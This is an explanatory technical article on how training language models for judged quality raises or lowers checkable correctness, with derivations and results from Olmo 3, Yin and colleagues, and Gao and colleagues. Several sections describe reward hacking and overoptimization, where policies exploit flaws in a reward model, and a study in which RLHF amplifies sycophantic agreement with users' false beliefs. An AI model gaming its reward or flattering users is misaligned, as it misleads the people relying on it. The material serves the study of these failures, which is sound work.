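# When training language models for judged quality helps or harms checkable correctness

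## Judged quality, checkable correctness and how one affects the other

After a language model learns to predict text, its developers train it further on two kinds of signal. Judged quality is how good an answer seems to a person, or to a model standing in for a person, without an answer key. Checkable correctness is whether the answer passes a test that does not depend on taste, such as comparison with an answer key, a unit test or a fact check. Developers train most assistants on both, often in separate stages, and training on one can raise or lower the other.

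A single training stage can improve correctness on one test and reduce it on another. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical paper on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists each model's scores after every stage. In the seven-billion-parameter "Think" model, one round of preference training raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 67.8 to 75.1. It also lowered the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions such as a word limit, from 77.9 to 75.9. Both are tests of correctness, so whether the stage helped correctness depends on which test is used.

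In this round, the developers took each preferred answer from a large model and each rejected answer from one about fifty times smaller, assuming that the larger model had written the better one. No person or judge compared the answers. The case is therefore good evidence of how the training method can affect scores on two tests at once, but much weaker evidence of the effect of human taste.

### How developers train a model after pretraining

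A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model given "What is the capital of France?" continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model on prompts paired with good answers. The model learns to predict the answers token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining. Because it learns by imitation, it gets no direct information about which of two acceptable answers is better or what to avoid.

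Preference optimization supplies that information through comparisons. An annotator, or a judge model, sees a prompt x and two answers and picks one. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then fit a reward model to these choices: a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for an answer y. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. For a chosen answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂,

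P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over all the recorded choices. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and no score marks the point at which an answer becomes correct. The formula also has no term for correctness. The reward model can learn to track correctness if annotators reliably pick the right answer, or length if they pick the longer one.

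Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for its starting point, the objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL term measures how far the policy π has drifted from π₀, as the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. The constant β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Developers include the term because the reward model was trained on a limited set of answers, and its scores become unreliable for answers very different from those. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the whole sequence in 2022, with about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on another 31,000, by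 Lambert's account.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. For a given reward, the objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the reward as β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). When two such rewards for the same prompt enter the Bradley–Terry formula, Z(x) cancels, and what remains is a loss that needs only the pairs:

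loss = −log σ( β log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] ).

The DPO loss rewards only a wider gap in likelihood between the preferred answer and the rejected one. Lambert notes that, in practice, training often makes both answers less likely, with a larger drop for the rejected one. The lost probability shifts to other answers, possibly ones that no comparison covered. This is one reason to measure correctness after DPO rather than infer it from the quality of the training pairs.

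Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, which typically gives a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. In *Olmo 3*, the mathematics verifier compares the final answer with a reference using symbolic algebra, the code verifier runs test cases, and the instruction verifier runs a small function for each constraint in the prompt. Many developers drop the KL penalty at this stage because a verifier is harder to exploit than a reward model.

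Training recipes differ in the order of their stages. Olmo 3 Think goes through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. DeepSeek R1, an early open reasoning model, started with fine-tuning on reasoning samples, followed by a large RLVR run, more fine-tuning, and finally reinforcement learning with both verifiers and preference reward models. Since then, several laboratories have begun training separate specialist models and merging their skills into one final model. The names of stages can also mislead. Olmo 3's last stage is called RLVR, but its reward for open-ended chat comes from a judge model.

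### Spillover, and two comparisons that resemble it

Let C(π) be the share of a test's questions that a policy answers correctly, averaged over sampled answers. The spillover of a preference stage onto correctness is

C(policy after the stage) − C(policy before the stage).

In the opening case, the spillover is +7.3 points on LiveCodeBench and −2.0 on IFEval. Negative spillover of this kind is one meaning of "alignment tax". The same subtraction also gives the change in judged quality across a stage of correctness training.

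Spillover depends on the whole training stage, including its prompts and answers, and changing the dataset can turn a gain into a loss. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied DPO to one small fine-tuned model, using each of several preference datasets separately. Before DPO, the model scored 42.1 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It scored 41.6 after training on code preferences, between 43.7 and 44.4 with each of four general datasets, and 44.9 with the best of the study's own mixtures. The loss from code preferences is small enough to be noise, but the results differ by more than three points across datasets, so it would be misleading to speak of a single effect of DPO on truthfulness.

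People often confuse spillover with the gap between a model's accuracy and the best that correctness training could have reached. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) show the difference. They trained copies of one four-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning, using the same algorithm and number of prompts but varying the prompts and the reward. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model scored 7.7. The copy trained on chat prompts with a reward model scored 11.7, and the copy trained on mathematics with a verifier scored 14.3.

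The spillover of the chat training is therefore +4.0 points, and its distance from the mathematics run is 2.6 points. Chat training made the model more accurate, but by less than mathematics training did, and someone who sees only the two trained models will mistake the smaller gain for a loss. The distance measures the gain forgone by not using the other training, so it depends on the comparison model. It grows to 4.4 points against General-Reasoner-4B, which scores 16.1 and whose developers used 46 times as many prompts. The distance can also be negative, as on GPQA, a science test, where the chat run reached 49.0 while the mathematics run stayed at the base model's 43.4.

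The correlation across finished models is an even less direct measure of spillover. It measures whether the models that judges like best are also the most accurate. A laboratory with more computing power or better data tends to do well on both counts, so the correlation can be strongly positive even if every preference stage lowers accuracy a little. It also depends on which models are in the sample. *Olmo 3* compares seven finished reasoning models of seven to nine billion parameters, and across them the correlation between the judged chat score and accuracy on AIME 2025 works out at about 0.3. Without OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B, which has the highest AIME score and nearly the lowest chat score, the correlation rises to about 0.8. Neither figure helps much in predicting what another round of preference training would do to any of the seven models.

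### The benchmarks and what they miss

Eight benchmarks recur in the research on this question. Six measure checkable correctness. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure judged quality.

| Benchmark | Task | Scoring | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | American competition mathematics, thirty problems a year, each with a whole number as its answer | Match with the answer key | Faulty reasoning that lands on the right number |
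| MATH500 | 500 competition problems, most of them easier than AIME | Match with the answer key | Gains in strong models, which already score near the top |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions with four options | Match with the correct option | Lucky guesses, worth about 25%, and the quality of the explanation |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming-contest problems | Test cases | Readability, and bugs that no test triggers |
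| HumanEval | 164 short Python functions | Unit tests | Errors that slip past a thin set of tests, and skill on larger programs |
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as length or required words | A rule for each instruction | Whether the content is true or any good |
| AlpacaEval | Everyday requests to an assistant | A judge model's choice between the answer and a reference model's, usually with a correction for length | Errors that the judge fails to notice |
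| Arena-Hard | Difficult requests from real users | A judge model's choice between the answer and a baseline model's | Errors that the judge fails to notice, and the judge's taste in style |

Answer keys have a further weakness, because a program has to find the answer in a response before it can compare it with the key. Yin and colleagues inspected the base model's failures on MATH500 and found that 1.8% of all its answers contained correct reasoning but presented the result in a form that the checker rejected. A training stage that only tidied up the formatting could therefore raise measured correctness by almost two points. In their chat-trained model the share was 0.8%, so formatting explains about one point of its 7.6-point gain.

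Small changes may also be due to chance. *Olmo 3* ran each evaluation three times on fourteen models and averaged the standard deviations. GPQA varied most, by about 1.5 points, followed by AlpacaEval at 1.2 and IFEval at 0.9. AIME, with 32 attempts at each problem, varied by 0.5 and LiveCodeBench by 0.3. The scores in the opening case are means of three runs, so evaluation noise would typically shift a difference on IFEval by about 0.7 points. A loss of two points is therefore probably real, and the gain on LiveCodeBench is much larger than the noise.

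The size of the loss is less certain. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, the paper's main results give IFEval scores of 83.9 before the preference stage and 80.6 after it, a loss of 3.3 points. A summary of instruction-following scores in the same paper gives 83.7 and 82.3, a loss of 1.4 points. Repeated evaluation also doesn't capture variation between training runs, which takes much more compute to measure.

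Judged scores depend so much on the judge that their absolute level is nearly meaningless. Yin and colleagues' chat-trained model won 61.2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons when Qwen2-72B-Instruct was the judge, but 21.9% when Gemini 3.8 Flash was. The order of the three models they tested with both judges did not reverse, and the chat-trained model kept a clear lead. On this evidence, it seems reasonable to trust a comparison of two checkpoints under one judge and to distrust a comparison of win rates from two different papers.

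### Word limits, biographies and unreadable proofs

Quality takes taste to judge and checkable correctness does not, whether the test concerns content or form. An instruction to answer in at most 200 words is a matter of checkable correctness because a program can count the words, even though many readers would call it a matter of style. The drop on IFEval in the opening case is therefore a loss of correctness. A judge may well prefer a rich answer of 260 words to a plain one of 190. Preference pairs often favor the longer answer, since judges tend to favor length and large models write longer answers than small ones. This is one way a preference stage could lower IFEval scores.

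A factual biography is only partly checkable. Records can settle a date of birth or a term in office, but there is no answer key for which episodes deserve a paragraph or whether the portrait is fair. Even for the checkable part, the result depends on what is counted. Suppose one biography makes ten claims, nine of them true, and another makes forty, of which thirty-four are true. The short one is more accurate, at 90% against 85%, but the long one contains almost four times as many true claims and six times as many false ones. If preference training moved a model from the short style to the long one, the spillover onto factuality would be negative when measured by the share of claims that are true and positive when measured by the number of true claims. Anyone reporting such spillover therefore has to specify which measure they mean.

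A language model can check correctness when it has a reference answer to compare against. In *Olmo 3*, the same model, Qwen3 32B, scores two kinds of chat answer during reinforcement learning. For some prompts it compares the response with a reference answer, so it works as a verifier, though a fallible one. For others it has only the response, so its score measures judged quality.

A proof can be correct even if nobody can follow it. If it is written in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker can confirm every step, however much readers dislike it. A proof in ordinary prose can be checked only by a reader, human or machine, and a reader who gets lost cannot confirm that it is correct. Benchmarks that score only the final answer don't detect this problem, so a model could come to write steadily more obscure solutions without lowering its AIME score.

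## How a reward for quality moves accuracy: the basic calculation

The exact solution of the preference objective is enough to work out what happens to accuracy on a prompt. Write s for 1/β, the strength of the training, so that s = 0 leaves the policy where it started. On one prompt the trained policy is

π_s(y) = π₀(y) · exp(s · r(y)) / Z_s.

In this idealized form, training only reweights the starting policy's answers.

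### Accuracy follows the covariance of reward and correctness

Let c(y) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that accuracy C(s) is the sum of π_s(y) · c(y) over all answers. The logarithm of the policy is log π₀(y) + s · r(y) − log Z_s. Differentiate it with respect to s: the first term is constant, the second gives r(y), and the derivative of log Z_s is the policy's current average reward, r̄. So

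dπ_s(y)/ds = π_s(y) · (r(y) − r̄).

An answer gains probability while its reward is above the current average and loses probability when it is below. Multiplying by c(y) and summing over answers gives the rate at which accuracy changes:

dC/ds = E[r · c] − E[r] · E[c] = Cov(r, c),

with every average taken under the current policy π_s. Since c takes only two values, the covariance can also be written as

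C(1 − C) · (average reward of correct answers − average reward of wrong answers).

The factor C(1 − C) is 0.25 when the model is right half the time and about 0.01 when it is right 99% of the time, so the same reward gap moves accuracy about 25 times faster in the first case. Only the gap between correct and incorrect answers to the same prompt matters. A reward model may score answers to easy questions high and answers to hard ones low. Its scores would then correlate with accuracy across a benchmark, even if they didn't push the policy toward the correct answer on any question.

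Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a matching formula for the whole change: C(s) − C(0) equals the covariance of c and exp(s · r) under the starting policy, divided by Z_s. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, derives the rate for a distribution over prompts instead of answers. The algebra holds for any property of an answer, and Shapira and colleagues apply it to agreement with a user's false belief.

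They also tested whether the sign of the reward gap predicts whether agreement with the user rises or falls. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they had public reward models score 128 responses per question, half agreeing with the user and half correcting the mistake. The agreeing responses earned a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled N responses from a different model and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-N). As N increased, agreement rose on the prompts where the agreeing responses had scored higher on average and fell on the others. Because selection also used reward, this result would be expected if both steps had used the same responses. Here, the gap measured on one model's responses also predicted how selection changed agreement in another's.

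### Four kinds of answer

Suppose that on some prompt a policy gives four kinds of answer: correct and plain with probability 0.4, correct and polished 0.1, wrong and polished 0.3, wrong and plain 0.2. The reward is a for polish plus b for correctness. Half the answers are correct, so the variance of correctness is 0.25. Polish has probability 0.4, and polish and correctness occur together with probability 0.1, so their covariance is 0.1 − 0.4 · 0.5 = −0.1. Accuracy therefore starts to move at the rate

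0.25b − 0.1a,

and it falls whenever b is less than 0.4a. With a = 1 and b = 0.2 the rate is −0.05, and full reweighting gives these figures:

| Strength s | Correct, plain | Correct, polished | Wrong, polished | Wrong, plain | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.266 | 0.181 | 0.444 | 0.109 | 0.447 | 0.71 |
| 2.5 | 0.101 | 0.308 | 0.560 | 0.031 | 0.409 | 0.95 |
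| 5 | 0.013 | 0.468 | 0.517 | 0.002 | 0.481 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.711 | 0.289 | 0.000 | 0.711 | 1.14 |

This reward favors correctness, in that it never ranks a wrong answer above an equally polished correct one. Accuracy still falls at first, because training mostly moves probability from plain answers to polished ones, and in this policy two thirds of the plain answers are correct but only a quarter of the polished ones. By strength 2.5, about 87% of the answers are polished, so little reward is left to gain from polish, and the 0.2 for correctness begins to have the larger effect on accuracy. Accuracy climbs back to 0.5 at a strength of about 5.4 and approaches 1 in the limit, since correct, polished answers have the highest reward.

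Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on the policy as much as on the reward. Suppose a policy has the same accuracy and the same share of polished answers, but its probabilities are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 in the order of the table. Polish and correctness are now uncorrelated, so the rate is 0.25b and any reward for correctness raises accuracy. If polished answers were correct more often than plain ones, accuracy would rise even with b = 0.

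The recovery at high strength may not carry over to real training, because it depends on the best answer starting with a probability of 0.1. A policy that concentrates entirely on an answer with starting probability p has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from the original policy. That is 2.3 nats here (a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms), but 13.8 nats for an answer that starts at one in a million. Most training stops well before a policy becomes that concentrated.

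### What the covariance formula leaves out

The formula describes the ideal end point for each strength, on a single prompt, with the reward fixed and every answer free to move independently. Actual training follows gradients from the current policy and can even move accuracy in the opposite direction. Suppose each of the four kinds of answer consists of a single answer with its own adjustable score (a logit). A plain policy gradient then raises each logit at the rate π(y) · (r(y) − r̄), so an answer's probability affects both how fast its logit moves and how much a given change in that logit affects accuracy. Accuracy initially changes at the rate 0.075b − 0.048a, and the break-even point rises from b = 0.4a to b = 0.64a. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, ideal reweighting would initially raise accuracy, while the gradient would lower it.

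In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) consider a best answer, a mediocre answer and many bad ones, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 in their simulations. If the mediocre answer starts out much more likely than the best one, the gradient first shifts probability to the mediocre answer, and the probability of the best answer falls. Learning then stalls, because gradients vanish once one answer has nearly all the probability. The delay grows without bound as the best answer's initial probability approaches zero, even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Giving the mediocre answer a falsely low score removes the delay, so an error in the reward can speed up learning.

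They found the same pattern in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained on prompts with two checkable constraints. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, giving half a point for each satisfied constraint sometimes taught the model only the easier one, while a reward for satisfying both allowed it to learn both. The theorems cover only a single prompt and a simplified policy.

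### From one prompt to another

Training a neural network on chat can change its accuracy on mathematics because it uses the same parameters for both. If the model were a table of independent probabilities, training on chat would not affect its mathematics.

Let θ be the vector of all the model's parameters, J(θ) the average reward on the training prompts and C(θ) the accuracy on some test. A small step of size η up the quality objective changes the parameters from θ to θ + η∇J. Expanding C around θ gives

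C(θ + η∇J) = C(θ) + η · (∇C · ∇J) + terms of order η².

To first order, the change in accuracy is the step size times the inner product of the gradients of the reward and of accuracy. It is positive if the parameter changes that make chat answers more pleasing also, on balance, make test answers more correct.

Suppose that only two parameters matter, one that makes the model work step by step and one that makes it accommodate the user's wishes freely. If the quality gradient is (0.3, 0.2) and the gradient of accuracy on a mathematics test is (0.5, −0.4), the inner product is 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07, and a step of size 0.1 raises accuracy by 0.7 points. On a test where working step by step helps less, with an accuracy gradient of (0.1, −0.4), the inner product is −0.05 and the same step lowers accuracy by half a point. One training stage can thus help one benchmark and hurt another, as in Olmo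 3's preference round, without any change in what the reward favors. To the extent that the chat prompts contained no competition mathematics, a gain like the one Yin and colleagues' chat-trained model made on AIME must also come from a positive inner product between the quality and accuracy gradients.

Shang and colleagues derive a related coupling between the answers to one prompt. The change in each answer's logit depends on its own reward and on the rewards of the other answers, weighted by how similar their internal features are in the model. The algebra also applies to answers to different prompts, although their theorems do not. It suggests that spillover should be largest between tasks whose good answers have similar internal features, which is hard to judge from the text of the prompts.

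The gradient formula holds for one small step. A training stage takes many steps, and both gradients change direction during it, so an inner product measured at the start may have the wrong sign by the end. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's update, so the actual step no longer points along ∇J and the inner product has to use the rescaled step. The formula also doesn't explain why two gradients agree or conflict, which has to be studied empirically.

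### When the sign changes during training

Accuracy falls at first in the four-answer example, but a more familiar pattern is an early gain followed by a loss. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct and earn a reward of 1. The rest are wrong and earn 0, except for one answer in a thousand that is wrong but earns 3 because of a flaw in the reward model. The initial covariance is strongly positive, at almost 0.25. Accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.72 at strength 1 and peaks at 0.81 near strength 1.8. As strength increases further, the policy shifts toward the wrong answer that earns 3, and accuracy drops to 0.54 at strength 3 and 0.14 at strength 4.

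This is overoptimization, where training against an imperfect reward eventually lowers the quality that the reward stands for while the reward keeps rising. The average reward never declines under this kind of reweighting, because its rate of change equals the variance of the reward, which cannot be negative. Checking the starting policy would probably not give warning either, since a sample of 100 answers would miss the flawed one nine times out of ten.

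Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human comparisons were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

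Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed

R = d(A − B · d) for best-of-n, and R = d(A − B · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where A and B are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = A/2B and is back at zero at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = exp(A/B − 1), and the gain is gone at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then checked it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it still held. The reinforcement learning form can't be right close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

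Larger proxies gave a smaller B and a higher peak. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selection would act partly on the noise. With equal variances for the noise and the gold score, half of any gain in the proxy score would be a gain in the gold score. Such noise lowers A but can never make the gold score fall. The decline, and most of B, must come from errors that depend on the kind of answer. For example, a proxy may score longer answers higher because it was trained on examples in which longer answers were better.

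The experiment is at best indirect evidence about checkable correctness. Its gold standard was a learned judge with no answer key, so the curves show how one judge's scores change when a model is trained on an imitation of that judge. The curves would not show a flaw shared by the judge and its imitation.

### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's win rates as the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

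The finding on policy size has held up less well. In a review of such results, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that it rests on two policy sizes, and that under direct methods a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. The two findings may be compatible. In DPO the policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model, and larger reward models did better in 2022 too.

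Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one in which the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M, where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. The part for K has a short proof. If rewards under the starting policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then for every positive t, a policy within K nats of the starting policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. Minimizing this bound over t gives σ√(2K). The gain is therefore at most two standard deviations of reward at two nats, and at most four at eight nats.

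The part for M follows from similar reasoning about the best answer among those the comparisons cover. Doubling the data supports only about 0.7 nats of further drift. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested, multiplies the gain by only about 1.4 in the law's simplest form.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80.3% for the square root of M. But log M explained 99.0%, so for that proxy the data support slow growth more strongly than the exact formula. For the larger proxies, the square root of log M had a clearer advantage over log M. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train policies, and the gold standard was again a reward model.

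### Must an imperfect reward eventually harm correctness?

There is a general argument that enough training on any imperfect reward should do harm. No reward captures everything that matters. Training pushes a model toward the answers with the highest reward, and at the extreme these are the answers whose reward most exceeds their worth.

Two theoretical results seem to support this. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves from five axioms that an optimized system will put too little effort into any quality its evaluation does not cover. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates an older theorem by Skalse and colleagues about "unhackable" rewards, which no change of policy can raise while lowering the true reward. If the set of possible policies is rich enough, an unhackable reward is either trivial or ranks all policies exactly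 as the true reward does.

Neither result proves the conclusion. Too little effort means falling short of the ideal, but a model can get better at mathematics while still falling short. Skalse and colleagues' theorem guarantees that there is some pair of policies that reward and truth rank differently, but training need not move from one to the other. (On a finite set of policies, a second theorem guarantees under mild conditions that imperfect but unhackable rewards exist.) The four-answer reward is a counterexample to the word "eventually". It is imperfect and does harm at moderate strength, yet accuracy is perfect in the limit, because the limit depends only on which answer has the highest reward.

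A developer who measures accuracy on held-out problems can also stop training when accuracy peaks. This works for mathematics and code, but much less well for open-ended advice, where true quality is hard to measure. Stopping early doesn't help when the covariance is negative from the start. Another option is to update the reward during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds, with a reward model trained on fresh comparisons in each, would add B · d · log k to the gold score. They assumed constant coefficients and did not run the experiment.

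KL penalties are the standard defense, but the evidence for them is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping in their runs. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. In the example with the flawed answer, capping the KL divergence at half a nat would stop training almost exactly at the peak, but choosing that cap requires knowing about the flaw.

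*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves that if the reward correlates positively with the true objective under the starting policy, then maximizing the reward minus a suitable penalty improves the true objective. A stronger correlation permits a weaker penalty. The penalty is the chi-squared divergence, which punishes concentration on rare answers far more severely than the KL divergence does. Raising an answer's probability from one in a thousand to one half contributes about 3 to the KL divergence and 250 to the chi-squared. In four test environments, one of them RLHF, the chi-squared penalty often gave a higher true reward than the KL penalty and was less sensitive to its setting. In the four-answer example, the correlation between reward and correctness is −0.22, so the guarantee does not cover correctness, however well the same reward tracks judged quality.

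The protection a KL penalty can offer also depends on how extreme the reward's errors get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as true utility plus error. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that large values become rare more slowly than any exponential, and that its chance of exceeding t is 1/t³. Raising the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds at least a point to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. Using even larger errors gives the same gain with less divergence, so a policy can reach arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in utility.

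This trick fails when the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by sampling tens of thousands of token sequences and by searching for sequences with extreme scores. The rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. A policy that used the best sequence from the search 1% of the time would have drifted 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 in reward. Developers can also prevent the trick by capping the reward.

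Light tails are enough to keep accuracy from falling only if the error is independent of correctness. If the reward is b for correctness plus an independent, light-tailed error, the error cancels out of the calculation, reweighting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(s · b), and accuracy can only rise. In the four-answer example, the error is polish, which never exceeds 1, but accuracy still falls because polish and correctness are negatively related. Kwa and colleagues give the same explanation for why Gao and colleagues saw a decline although reward models appear light-tailed. They say the answers with the largest errors probably also tend to be worse, but they don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

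If so, the number of errors a reward model makes should be a poor guide to the damage, because an error changes little when the policy rarely gives the answer in question or when a bad answer still scores below average. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the truth. A reward model's ranking accuracy was only weakly related to how much the trained policy improved. Ignoring the errors that are harmless under their theory usually improved the prediction, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

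## Gains in math and code from training on chat preferences

Rewarding models for quality can raise or lower their accuracy, and in several experiments it has raised accuracy a lot. Reinforcement learning on everyday requests, with responses scored only by a reward model, has made models better at competition mathematics and programming. The same training has often made them worse at following exact instructions.

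### One recipe with different prompts and rewards

Yin and colleagues ran the best-controlled experiment. It includes the comparison of chat training with mathematics training discussed earlier, and it varies the prompts and the reward separately. The team drew 5,000 prompts from each of three sources: competition mathematics, web questions on many subjects (mostly science and engineering), and UltraFeedback, a public collection of chat requests. The mathematics problems and web questions have answer keys, so the team trained on each of those sets twice, once with a verifier and once with a reward model that had no access to the key. For chat requests they used only the reward model. Every run had 60 rounds of training, no KL penalty and a limit of 3,072 tokens per answer.

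They repeated part of the experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The table also includes MBPP, another set of short Python tasks.

| Starting model | Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 |
| | Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 |
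| | Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 |
| | Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 68.4 | 8.5 | 32.9 | 43.1 | 14.2 |
| | Mathematics, verifier | 82.4 | 13.5 | 87.2 | 65.7 | 35.6 |
| | Mathematics, reward model | 79.8 | 14.9 | 88.4 | 66.4 | 39.1 |
| | Chat, reward model | 81.0 | 15.7 | 90.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 43.6 | 2.8 | 54.9 | 51.4 | 20.8 |
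| | Mathematics, verifier | 46.8 | 3.5 | 56.7 | 56.6 | 23.3 |
| | Mathematics, reward model | 47.8 | 3.7 | 56.1 | 54.4 | 29.9 |
| | Chat, reward model | 47.2 | 2.5 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 35.1 |

In the 4B model, chat training came within 0.6 points of mathematics training on both MATH500 and HumanEval. On HumanEval, 0.6 points is one problem. Only 4.4% of the chat requests were about mathematics, but 24% were about technology and computing, so the chat data was closer to programming than to mathematics.

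Yin and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics still helps with the hardest problems, because the chat-trained 4B model trails by 2.6 points on AIME. This evidence is weak, since the chat-trained model scores higher at 8B, and two runs of another configuration that differed only in their random seed were 1.5 points apart. The shortfall on MBPP is more consistent, at two to five points in all three models.

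The gain on MATH500 seems mostly real, since formatting accounts for only about one point of it. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of all answers to 20.0% after chat training and 19.6% after mathematics training. But this category also includes outputs that repeat a phrase endlessly or merely restate the problem, so a model that only stopped looping would also appear to reason better.

The gain in code is harder to interpret because the scores depend heavily on whether a model presents its program in a usable form. One pass through the chat prompts lowered the 4B model's HumanEval score from 58.5 to 20.1, and one through the mathematics prompts with a verifier lowered it to 7.3. After five passes, both runs scored above 80. A model doesn't lose and regain programming skill in twenty rounds of training, and Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned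 the response format. The 8B base model starts well below the 4B model on HumanEval, and its MBPP score of 43.1 would be 9.8 without a repair step that turns wrongly written line breaks into real ones. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct could already present an answer properly, and it solved three more HumanEval problems after chat training. Much of the 4B model's 24-point gain therefore probably comes from better presentation.

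Multiple-choice results need similar caution. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) rescored the outputs of four models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using a program that reads an answer wherever the model states it. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, 82% of the gain measured by standard scoring programs disappeared, because training had mainly taught the models to put their answers where those programs could read them. On free-form mathematics, where the models already did so, almost none of the gain was due to format. By analogy, the chat-trained 4B model's improvement on GPQA is weaker evidence than its improvement on MATH500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at 10.1 on GPQA, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer.

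Training on correctness raised judged quality less than chat training did. The 4B model scored 29.9 on AlpacaEval after training with a verifier on mathematics prompts, compared with 61.2 after chat training. Length and formatting don't explain the gap, because chat training still led by 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard with style control, a statistical adjustment that removes their effect. The 4B model started at 4.3 on AlpacaEval, so 29.9 is still a large gain, but most of it may come from learning to give a complete, well-formed answer. The Llama model could already do that, and training with the verifier added only 2.5 points to its score.

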